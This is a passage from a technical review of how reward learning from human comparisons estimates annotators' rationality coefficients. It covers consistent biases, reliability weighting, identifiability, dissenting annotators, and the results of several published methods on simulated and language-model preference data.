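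Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, built an early benchmark for this situation. They made β depend on the pair being compared, with its highest value at the centre of a teacher's specialty and lower values further away, following a bell curve. Four simulated teachers with different specialties but the same true reward compared clips from two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. PEBBLE, a leading algorithm at the time, learned from the comparisons. For each pair, the researchers picked either a random teacher or the one with the highest β.

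Using the best-qualified teacher raised the average final score from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. Each condition had only five runs, and the balancing scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 330 in both conditions. Some pairs fell between specialties, so no teacher judged them well. When the researchers favoured pairs of similar clips about which the reward model was uncertain, the scores rose slightly further, to 794 and 939.

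The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by knowing each person's expertise, but not how to determine it. The researchers supplied the β functions themselves and acknowledged that developers can't observe these functions in real people.

Later methods try to learn expertise from the labels. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) describe a method by Czempin and others that fits a reward model together with a coefficient β_i(s) for annotator i in context s. The method doesn't allow negative coefficients, and it uses a trusted set of labels to decide which version of the model to keep. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the scale model of Fiebig and colleagues so that the scale depends on the annotator's context and is estimated jointly with the reward.

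Letting β vary by subject creates a further ambiguity, even if all annotators have the same utilities. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so no label compares a medical answer with a tax answer. β and the utility gaps can therefore be rescaled separately for each subject, and the labels can't show whether people care less about tax answers or understand them less. A developer who lets β vary freely has to fix a unit for each subject or assume some connection between subjects, for example that polite wording adds the same utility in both.

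### Consistent mistakes

An annotator can be consistently wrong. Someone who reads carefully but believes that Jacob Zuma is still president might pick the Zuma answer 95 times in 100. The fitted model then assigns that answer a utility advantage of about 3, even though the annotator wants a correct answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback, and analyses when their values remain ambiguous even with such a model.

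Habits can do the same. Suppose the hurried annotator also leans towards longer answers, so that the log-odds of choosing a over b are

0.5[u(a) − u(b)] + 2[L(a) − L(b)],

where L is an answer's length in hundreds of words. If the correct answer is better by a gap of 1 but 200 words shorter, the log-odds are 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. The annotator picks it only 3% of the time. Asked twice, they give the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the careful annotator, who has no such habit. A reliability score that relied on repeated questions would rank the biased annotator higher.

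The habit doesn't cause a poor fit either, because a steady preference for a format or a length fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves. In the example, the fitted utility is 0.5u + 2L, which still gives each answer a single score. Averaging over many annotators won't remove the habit if most of them share it. A shared habit can reverse the fitted gap between two answers, whereas random mistakes by people with the same preferences shrink it.

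There is some evidence of such habits in real labels. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to predict overall quality scores from the errors that annotators had marked. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the scores, but much less than some other faults did. Annotators also rated answers that a model had written for a different prompt. They marked these down for factual errors too, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Annotators' general impression of an answer may therefore affect their judgment of its accuracy, even when they are asked about accuracy separately.

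It is harder to show that annotators overvalue length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of work that researchers had designed to differ in quality. About 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was associated with length. But the better work was also usually longer, and the paper cautions that greater length may be a natural feature of quality. Annotators who valued thoroughness could therefore have produced the same labels as annotators who simply favored length.

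One response to consistent error is to allow negative coefficients. Hosseini and colleagues fit one shared reward and a coefficient for each annotator. If someone's labels consistently oppose the fitted reward, their coefficient becomes negative and the fit reverses their labels. In simulations, the method found the correct direction in about 99% of settings where most annotators were reliable. The method needs a reliable majority because reversing the reward and all the coefficients together leaves every choice probability unchanged.

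A negative coefficient suits an annotator who has misread the instructions and keeps marking the worse answer. It doesn't suit an annotator who prefers long answers, because their labels are correct whenever the better answer is longer. Reversing those labels would turn a preference for long answers into one for short answers.

### Lowering β for doubtful comparisons

If an annotator is reliable on some pairs and not on others, a developer can adjust β for each comparison. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) modify the Bradley–Terry model to reflect how well each piece of feedback is likely to match the annotator's true preferences. Their method, reliability-aware preference learning, can use signals such as the time an annotator spent or a model's prediction of how hard the pair is.

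Suppose annotators pick the accurate answer 82% of the time in the half of the pairs where the facts are easy to check, and 53% of the time in the half where they are hard to check. Overall, they pick it 67% of the time, so an ordinary fit with one utility for accuracy gives a utility gap of 0.73 between the accurate and inaccurate answers. A developer who knows that β is 1 on the first half and 0.08 on the second recovers a gap of 1.5. Singhal and colleagues likewise found that their adjusted models assigned a higher value to factual accuracy than existing methods did, in a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable.

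But the same labels would arise if β were 1 throughout and people cared very little about the obscure facts. The developer therefore has to know in advance whether people have trouble checking these facts or care little about them.

Adjusting β cannot reverse a majority. If three out of four annotators choose a misleading answer over a better one, the fitted reward gap for that pair alone (better minus misleading) is −ln 3/β, which is −1.1 with β = 1 and −11 with β = 0.1. A low β reduces the pair's influence when other labels largely determine the reward, but it makes the error larger when no other labels bear on the pair.

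*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β depend on which answer the annotator chose. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.982, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.018.

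With these values, three labels for a tempting wrong answer and one for the correct answer give a fitted gap of about 3.6 in favour of the correct one. A single trusted label could outweigh as many as 54 distrusted ones. The formula no longer describes how people choose, because its probabilities for the two possible labels add up to 1.46 in this example. β is now a weight representing the judge's confidence in each label.

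The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions about biases such as the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a biased one. They simulated the annotators' choices, usually with the biased answer preferred three times as often as the correct one.

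Before any of this training, the chatbot answered correctly 42.4% of the time on the larger set of about 29,000 questions. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, none of the other fixed values of β did better than β = 1. This was expected, because rescaling can't reverse a majority. On the smaller set, the adjustment raised accuracy from about 10% to 49.2%, but the test used only 21 questions.

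The gains depended on how reliably the judge recognized each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognized more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 percentage point. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong side, and they chose θ and k to separate known correct answers from known biased ones.

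The method therefore requires a list of biases and some examples with known answers. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argues that the method does this only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, but psychology provides no correct answer for the two goldfish poems, or for how warm or agreeable a chatbot should be.

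Xu and colleagues try to avoid such outside knowledge by estimating a flip probability for each comparison from the data. They predict it from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the current fitted rewards. These inputs include the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer, so the method can learn that annotators slip more often when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they lean towards the longer answer. Their proof that the estimated flip probabilities converge also assumes that the fitted preferences are already accurate.

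*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the label matches the true preference rather than reversing it. Any ranking of the answers can then fit the data, because each label that contradicts the ranking can receive a weight of 0. To resolve this, the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalizes departures from that assumption. The assumption favours the biased answer if three-quarters of annotators share a bias, and it treats the remaining quarter's taste as a mistake if three-quarters simply prefer the first goldfish poem.

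## Estimating rationality coefficients when annotators share values

Annotators who label the South African president pair are all trying to name the same person, and they disagree only because some of them know more or read more carefully. When all annotators judge the same quantity and differ only in how much noise they add, a developer has a good reason to estimate each annotator's rationality coefficient, because the less noisy annotators' labels are better evidence and should count for more.

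### How much more a better judge should count

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the ideal weights in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman reached the same result in 1984. Suppose a group votes on a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and either answer is equally likely to be the correct one beforehand. Person i votes for the correct answer with probability p_i, independently of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p_i/(1 − p_i). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the group is right most often if it gives each vote the weight

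ln[p_i/(1 − p_i)]

and picks the answer with the larger total. A person who guesses gets a weight of zero.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, p_i is σ(β_iΔ), where Δ is now the utility gap that all annotators share. The ideal weight is therefore β_iΔ. On the president pair, which has a gap of 1, the careful annotator's vote has a weight of 3 and the hurried annotator's has a weight of 0.5. The careful vote counts six times as much on every pair, because Δ is the same for both annotators. A careful annotator's labels also lean further from 50%, which is why the effective weight in the shared-reward fit is proportional to β².

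Weighting the votes can make the group much more accurate. If one careful and four hurried annotators each vote once on the president pair, a simple majority is right 83% of the time, while a vote with the ideal weights is right 95% of the time. The four hurried votes have a combined weight of only 2, which is less than the careful annotator's weight, so the careful annotator always decides the result.

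The result assumes that the annotators' errors are independent and that the developer already knows each p_i. If the four hurried annotators all consulted the same outdated web page, their four votes would be about as informative as one.

### Evidence and authority

A label can be evidence about something that doesn't depend on the annotator, such as who is president, whether a program runs, or whether a summary contains a claim that isn't in the original article. A label can also have authority, as a ballot does. The first goldfish poem is better for a particular reader because that reader prefers it, and another reader's labels can't correct this, however consistent they are. The reader may still click the wrong poem by accident, but then the developer should ask the same reader again.

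The argument for estimating β applies to labels that serve as evidence, such as when a company hires annotators to apply a written standard like "mark which answer follows the user's formatting instructions". The company decides what counts as good, and the annotators supply evidence about which answer meets that standard. The argument gets weaker if the standard is "choose the more helpful answer" and each annotator has to decide what helpful means.

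Many labels provide evidence and also reflect the annotator's taste, such as the choice between a complete but curt medical answer and a kinder, less complete one. A single rationality coefficient raises or lowers the weight of both together.

Some published examples fit the assumption of shared values better than others. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student and asks professors which types of paper are most relevant to the student's research. There is only one student, so the professors' opinions are all evidence about the same research. In their second example, the "teachers" are Covid-19 tests, which have no preferences. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, imagine a system that asks its users to compare restaurants.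 The model gives all users the same weights for cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. People may well agree about cleanliness, but they can disagree about spiciness without anyone being mistaken. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that individual tastes could lead teachers to disagree, and leave that case to future work.

Even when annotators share values, estimated rationality coefficients can cause harm. Freedman and colleagues warn that the estimates may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system that prefers "rational" teachers would rarely consult some groups. They recommend auditing the estimates for such patterns.

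### What shared values allow a developer to identify

One annotator's choices reveal only the product of β and utility. A second annotator with the same utilities adds new information. On a pair with a shared gap Δ, the log-odds of their choices are β_1Δ and β_2Δ, and dividing one by the other gives

β_1Δ / β_2Δ = β_1/β_2.

For the president pair, the log-odds are 3 and 0.5, so the careful annotator's coefficient is six times the hurried annotator's. The overall unit remains unknown because two observed frequencies can't determine three unknowns. A developer who wants only a shared ranking can set either annotator's coefficient to 1, because the choice doesn't change the ranking or the annotators' relative weights.

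If the annotators share utilities, the ratio of their log-odds must be the same for every pair, which a developer can check. On the politeness pair from earlier, the log-odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the ratio is again 6. A ratio that varied widely between pairs would show that the annotators' utilities differ or that some pairs are especially hard for one of them. But a constant ratio doesn't prove that they share utilities, because a person who cares a sixth as much about everything would produce the same labels as one who judges six times as erratically.

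The check also needs a lot of data. With 100 judgments of the president pair from each annotator, the estimated ratio of 6 has a standard error of about 2.6, most of which comes from the hurried annotator. Developers pool judgments across many pairs, which works as long as the annotators' pairs overlap.

In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) use this principle in an algorithm that jointly estimates the utilities of items and the rationality of each person who compares them. They show that when people share utilities, their choices identify the ratios between their rationality coefficients without additional calibration data. In their experiments, artificial agents that used the learned utilities as rewards did better with jointly estimated utilities than with utilities that assumed equal rationality.

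Freedman and colleagues prove a version for a single pair. Let P be the probability that a teacher picks the worse of two items. Their estimate of the teacher's coefficient is

ln(1/P − 1),

which is the log-odds of picking the better item, or β times the gap. Estimates from the same pair are therefore on a common scale for all teachers, and dividing by the gap, if the developer knows it, gives β itself.

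The formula was tested on two simulated teachers with coefficients of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps of random behaviour, the estimates were rescaled so that the larger one equalled 1. Across 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a competent teacher from one who is nearly guessing, but not to show that one coefficient is a hundred times the other. A nearly random teacher could easily receive a quarter of the competent teacher's weight.

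For the Covid-19 tests, the researchers assumed a value for the utility gap between a healthy and an infected patient, and used published data on how often each test detects an infection. This gave coefficients of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory PCR test. Outside medicine, developers rarely have published accuracy figures for their teachers.

### Learning the reward and the coefficients together

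In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun estimate consistency from annotators' characteristics. A person with characteristics x chooses answer a over answer b with probability

σ(s(x)[r(a) − r(b)]),

where r is a reward that everyone shares and s(x) takes the place of β. Both r and s are weighted sums of known features. The developer has to estimate both sets of weights, which multiply each other, so the likelihood can have several peaks. But if one set stays fixed, the likelihood has no false peaks in the other set. The researchers therefore use alternating gradient descent. Each round takes a small step that improves the reward weights, then a small step that improves the weights in s. They prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the true values. The remaining squared error then shrinks in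 proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels.

As usual, the fit needs a unit. Liu, Lu and Sun write

s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x),

where the fit estimates γ, while ψ₀ is a known function that enters with a fixed weight of 1. Without ψ₀, doubling γ and halving every reward would leave all choice probabilities the same. The researchers state that this known component is essential for identification.

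The choice of ψ₀ also determines the sign of the estimated reward. In the simulation, x is a random number with mean zero, ψ₀(x) = x, and the true scale is x + x²/3 + x³/2. This scale is negative whenever x is negative, so about half of the simulated annotators tend to choose the worse answer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the scale would explain the labels equally well, but x would then have a weight of −1, and the method fixes that weight at +1. The fit therefore recovers the correct sign because the researchers chose a ψ₀ with the correct sign. If a developer chose a characteristic associated with less consistent judgment, fixing its weight at +1 could reverse the sign of the best-fitting reward.

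When the method was given the right component, its 95% intervals contained the true parameters in 95% to 96% of cases over 2,000 trials. With 200 labels, the intervals were very wide, averaging 2.5 in length for parameters between 0.25 and 0.5. With 600 labels, the average length fell to 1.3.

The researchers then applied the method to PRISM, whose roughly 1,500 annotators come from 75 countries. They turned annotators' scores into 42,306 pairs and described each annotator by characteristics such as age, education, religion and experience with language models. The first entry in this list served as ψ₀. The table shows some of the estimated effects on s, all of which differ significantly from zero.

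| Characteristic | Effect on estimated rationality |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Lives in the United States | +0.158 |
| Never married | +0.130 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 |

Liu, Lu and Sun interpret these as differences in rationality. This is plausible for familiarity with language models, but harder to believe for marital status, which has 14 times the effect of fluent English. People who have never married may instead have stronger preferences, or tastes closer to the fitted reward. The model assumes that everyone shares one reward, which rules out both explanations, so narrow intervals around the estimates aren't evidence for the rationality interpretation.

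In their practical test, a chatbot generated up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. The researchers picked one answer either by its estimated reward or by the lower end of the reward's confidence interval, and a separate reward model scored the chosen answers. Using the lower end won 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Both methods used the same fitted reward, so the test shows a benefit of allowing for uncertainty but doesn't compare this reward with one that assumes equal rationality.

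### When a noisier annotator is more informative

A perfectly consistent annotator can show which answer is better but not by how much. In the conference example by Freedman and colleagues, application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5, and theory papers 1. A conference with mostly application papers has an average value of 6.6, and one with mostly benchmark papers 5.6, so the system should recommend the first. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the system should recommend the second. A professor who never makes mistakes would rank the three types of paper the same way in both cases.

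Barnett and colleagues point out that mistakes provide the missing information, because people mix up two options more often when the gap is small. A single label from an annotator with coefficient β carries an amount of information about the gap Δ equal to

β²p(1 − p), with p = σ(βΔ).

A higher β raises the first factor but pushes p(1 − p) towards zero. For a given gap, the product is largest when βΔ is about 2.4, so the most informative annotator picks the better answer about 92% of the time. The table shows how many labels a developer who already knows the annotator's coefficient would need to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.2.

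| True gap | Careful annotator (β = 3) | Hurried annotator (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 410 |
| 1 | 61 | 430 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 510 |
| 4 | 450,000 | 950 |

The careful annotator's answers are better for estimating gaps below about 1.7, and the hurried annotator's are better for larger gaps. But an annotator can also be too noisy to be useful. One of the simulated professors has a coefficient of 0.01 and picks the better of application and benchmark papers only 50.7% of the time. Estimating the gap of 3 with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers from this professor.

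Barnett and colleagues built an algorithm that asks whichever teacher is likely to improve its estimate the most. They simulated 21 teachers with rationality coefficients (β) from 0 to 4, who compared 100 random pairs of restaurants, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The algorithm learned the reward more accurately this way than by always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the one with β = 1, or choosing a teacher at random. It began with highly rational teachers, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, and moved to noisier ones as its estimate became more certain. Freedman and colleagues extended the approach to systems that must also decide when to stop asking and act. In their simulations, systems that chose their teacher earned more reward than those given a random one.

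These results are consistent with the ideal vote weights, which concern the direction of a preference, but they mean that discarding low-β annotators can throw away information about its size. To use this information, the developer must know β accurately. If they believe the hurried annotator's coefficient is 1 when it is 0.5, every gap they infer from that person's mistakes will be half its true size. Barnett and colleagues assume all coefficients are known.

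### Does a better coefficient produce a better reward?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested the value of a fitted coefficient by assigning people reward functions to pursue. They used simulated grid worlds in which the colour of each cell determined its reward. They first collected feedback from a person pursuing a known reward function, which let them estimate β directly. They then used that β to infer a reward function that was hidden from the system. The feedback consisted of comparisons between two routes, demonstrations of a good route, or commands to stop a robot partway along its route.

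With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann-rational model, fitting β led to much better rewards than assuming β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy, and the results were close to those with the true β. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. To see why, suppose the hurried annotator, whose correct coefficient is 0.5, chooses the worse answer in a pair with a gap of 2. Under the true reward, this label has a probability of 27% with the correct coefficient but 0.25% with an assumed coefficient of 3. With the higher coefficient, the fit will move a long way from the true reward to make this one mistake more probable. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low value when in doubt.

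This advice concerns the absolute level of β, which can't be estimated from the labels of people with shared values. The level matters here because the researchers set the size of the possible rewards in advance. In an ordinary fit with no limits on the reward, getting β wrong by the same factor for every annotator only rescales the fitted reward.

Fitting β also improved the inferred rewards when simulated people erred systematically by being short-sighted or giving too much weight to extreme moments. It didn't help when they were too optimistic about the results of their actions, because no single coefficient described their behaviour well across different rewards.

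Seven real people then each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. β was estimated from four of the functions and tested on the remaining one. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations, which were deliberately made difficult by having the controls slip. It made little difference for comparisons, because people judged them almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the system could choose which type of feedback to request.

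The study found no clear gain for comparisons, which are the part relevant to RLHF. But comparing two routes by the colours of their cells is much easier than comparing two essays, so β could matter more for language. Ghosal and colleagues concede that getting a person to internalise a known reward function may be difficult in practice. Whether calibration can serve as a general remedy is a separate question.

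### Reliability is not the same as a rationality coefficient

Most methods for language-model data instead use the model of flipped labels again, but estimate a separate probability η_i that each annotator i reports the true preference. In that model, a flip is equally likely whether the two answers are almost tied or far apart. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, by contrast, the hurried annotator is right 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 4.

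Treating reliability as fixed changes how much each annotator's vote counts. Suppose half of the pairs have a utility gap of 1 and half have a gap of 4. The careful annotator is right 97.6% of the time overall and the hurried one 75.2%. If a developer treats these figures as fixed reliabilities, the ideal weights are 3.7 and 1.1, so a careful vote counts 3.4 times as much as a hurried one. With the true coefficients, it counts 6 times as much.

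Reliability is a probability, so it needs no unit, but the model still sets the unit of utility by assuming that all annotators have the same choice curve before any flips, usually with β = 1. If their rationality coefficients differ, the estimated reliabilities reflect part of that difference, and how much depends on the pairs each annotator saw.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate these reliabilities while training a chatbot. Their method alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability w that each label is correct. If the current model gives the label a probability of p, then

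w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Next it trains the chatbot with w as the target, instead of treating each label as certain, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. For example, if the model gives a label a 10% chance and the annotator's reliability is 0.9, then w is 0.5. If the reliability is 0.6, w is only 0.14. The label's pull on the model is w − p, so the lower reliability reduces it from 0.4 to 0.04.

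Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities are already perfect. They also randomly flip labels in copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and find that the estimates closely follow the actual error rates. This experiment shows that the method can measure random flips, but it doesn't test the method on annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs.

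### Gains on language-model data

Cao and colleagues added their method to four popular training algorithms, including direct preference optimization (DPO). They evaluated the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. Huang and colleagues used the same benchmark for their method, which describes each annotator with a table of labelling probabilities. The table below shows how often each chatbot won after DPO training, adjusted for the length of its answers.

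| Estimate and training data | Chatbot | Ordinary DPO | With reliability | Separate estimate for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability, UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% | No |
| Flip probability, UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% | No |
| Flip probability, MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% | Yes |
| Flip probability, MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% | Yes |
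| Labelling table, MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% | Yes |
| Labelling table, MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% | Yes |
| Labelling table, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 31.8% | No |
| Labelling table, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 46.4% | No |

The largest gain in the table, 7 percentage points, was on the UltraFeedback data. These data had no annotator identities, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one person with one reliability. The gain must therefore come from trusting surprising labels less, rather than from telling annotators apart. It also depended on the starting value of that reliability. A value of 0.9 produced the win rate of 35.5%, but 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all produced about 31%, which is closer to the 28.5% for ordinary DPO. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, reached 29.7%. With two other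 training algorithms, label smoothing did better than the reliability estimates on one of the chatbots.

MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, so Cao and colleagues could estimate a reliability for each one. Win rates rose by 3.0 and 4.4 points, similar to the gains on the other dataset with a single reliability for everyone. They compared the separate estimates only with ordinary DPO, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from accounting for differences between annotators.

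Huang and colleagues used a stronger baseline, in which everyone's labels count equally towards a verdict for each pair. Their method improved on it in all four DPO comparisons in the table. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the Llama chatbot's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the Qwen chatbot's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came from adding the method to another training algorithm, SimPO, on HelpSteer2. The Llama chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.6% to 40.3%, and its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. But SimPO alone had lowered this chatbot's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, so the method recovered only part of the loss.

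Part of these improvements may come from removing contested pairs. The method discards pairs it classifies as ties, which made up 29% of the MultiPref pairs, compared with 12% under equal votes. As a partial control, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators had marked with the lowest confidence. This raised the Llama chatbot's win rate from 35.6% to 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for the full method. But two annotators can be sure of opposite preferences, so removing low-confidence pairs doesn't necessarily remove contested ones. A better control would remove as many closely divided pairs as the method discards and count the remaining votes equally.

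The individual scores are also hard to interpret as measures of carefulness. Each score is the mean of an annotator's accuracy on pairs where the first answer is better, on pairs where the second is better, and on ties. Someone who never reports a tie can therefore score at most 0.67, however well they judge the other pairs. The average score in MultiPref was 0.65. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers grouped its labels by their position in each record. The six groups' scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but each group may include labels from many people.

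### Differences in how people use a rating scale

Some datasets contain ratings as well as choices. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a finished reward model to each person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The method predicts person j's rating of an answer as

m_j × r + c_j,

where r is the reward model's score. The offset c_j is higher for generous raters, and the slope m_j is larger for people who spread their ratings more widely. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves them towards the average for all raters. The weight on the person's own slope is

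τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of slopes between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If V is three times τ², the person's own estimate gets a quarter of the weight.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM annotators. Fitting a single line to everyone predicted held-out ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line to each annotator reduced the error to 23.7, and moving those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, an 8.6% improvement over the single line. A control with shuffled reward scores showed that part of the gain came from knowing who rates generously. The slopes contributed a smaller part.

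The equivalent of β is the slope divided by the size of a person's random errors, so neither the slope nor the offset alone measures how consistently the person chooses. Suppose one annotator uses the whole scale while another stays between 40 and 60, and the second person's random errors are smaller in the same proportion. Their slopes differ, but both rate the better answer higher equally often. Adjusting the slope and offset leaves the order of the answers unchanged as long as the slope is positive, so the accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both before and after the adjustment, as Raj had predicted.

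Raj also tested whether characteristics such as age, education and English fluency could replace individual estimates. Of the six tested, only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that predict consistency from demographics, including the one Liu, Lu and Sun applied to the same dataset. Rating slopes and choice consistency are different quantities, but a coefficient for "people aged 55 to 64" may still describe most individuals in that group poorly.

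### What success on a benchmark can show

The clearest evidence that rationality coefficients can be estimated comes from simulations, where researchers know the true reward and can measure how closely a method recovers it. The simulated teachers in these studies share one reward by design. The results show that the method works when teachers share a reward, and how much data it needs, but they can't show that real annotators share values.

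Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 use real prompts but a single language model as the judge. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer thorough answers and pick them 90% of the time, while the other three prefer brief answers and pick those 90% of the time. Thorough answers then win 66% of the pooled comparisons. A shared-reward fit that doesn't allow negative coefficients gives the three annotators who prefer brief answers a coefficient of zero, and thorough answers win 90% of the remaining comparisons. If the judge also favours thorough answers, the reward model from this fit will produce a higher score than one trained on the pooled labels. The improvement would be the same whether the three annotators had misread the instructions or really wanted brief answers. Testing against majority labels has the same weakness, because the majority here always prefers thorough answers.

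A developer could learn more by fitting three models to the same labels and comparing how well they predict each person's held-out choices. The first would have one coefficient for everybody, the second a separate coefficient for each person, and the third a separate reward function for each person. If separate coefficients predicted better than a common one, the annotators would differ in consistency or in how strongly they care. If separate reward functions predicted better still, the annotators would differ in what they value, and a careful annotator's label would no longer be better evidence of what a hurried annotator wants than the hurried annotator's own label.

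## Estimating rationality coefficients when annotators' values differ

When an annotator disagrees with the others, a shared-reward fit can account for the disagreement only by lowering that annotator's rationality coefficient. This is appropriate if the annotator clicked carelessly, but not if they prefer the second goldfish poem and everyone else prefers the first. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between an annotator's label and their own judgment. By that definition, an annotator who always picks their favourite poem makes no errors, even if nobody shares their taste. We call such an annotator a dissenter.

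### How dissent lowers the coefficient

Suppose three annotators compare three answers, A, B and C. The first two assign them utilities of 1, 0 and −1. The third ranks the answers in reverse, with utilities of −1, 0 and 1. All three have β = 1 and label each pair equally often.

The fit starts with the same coefficient for everyone. Two of the three annotators prefer A, so the fitted reward ranks A first, but only 0.28 above B. The third annotator usually chooses the option this reward ranks lower, so a lower coefficient makes their labels more probable. The fit multiplies each label's effect on the reward by the annotator's coefficient, so lowering the third annotator's coefficient moves the reward towards the other two annotators' preferences. The fitted gaps then grow, which makes the third annotator's labels even less probable and favours lowering their coefficient further.

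The table shows this process, with the first two coefficients held at 1 to fix the unit. The last column gives the slope of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the third coefficient, for one label per pair. A negative slope means lowering the coefficient improves the fit.

| Third annotator's coefficient | Fitted gap between A and B | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.97 |
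| 0.25 | 0.79 | −1.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.22 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0 |

If coefficients can't be negative, the third annotator's coefficient stops at zero, and their labels no longer affect the reward. The fitted gap is then 1, although the average gap over the three annotators is 1/3. If negative coefficients are allowed, the third annotator's coefficient continues to −1. The model then matches every choice frequency, but it counts each of that annotator's votes for C over A as a vote for A over C.

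The size of the majority does not affect the gap between A and B in the shared-reward fit. If 51% of annotators had the first ranking and 49% the reverse, A would still lead by 1, because any majority drives the other side's coefficients to zero or below. A pooled fit would put A ahead by only 0.02.

Differences in steadiness can even make the fit favor the smaller group's preference. Suppose one careful annotator (β = 3) prefers A and several hurried ones (β = 0.5) prefer B, all by a gap of 1, and coefficients can't be negative. The fit can match the careful annotator's preference and set the hurried annotators' coefficients to zero, which treats them as guessing, or do the reverse. Compared with treating everyone as guessing, matching the careful annotator raises the log-likelihood by 0.502 per label from that person, while matching the hurried annotators raises it by only 0.030 per label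 from each of them. With up to 16 hurried annotators, the best fit therefore sets all their coefficients to zero. But an algorithm that starts with equal coefficients begins with the pooled fit, which favors B once there are four hurried annotators, and it then sets the careful annotator's coefficient to zero. With 4 to 16 hurried annotators, the result therefore depends on the starting coefficients.

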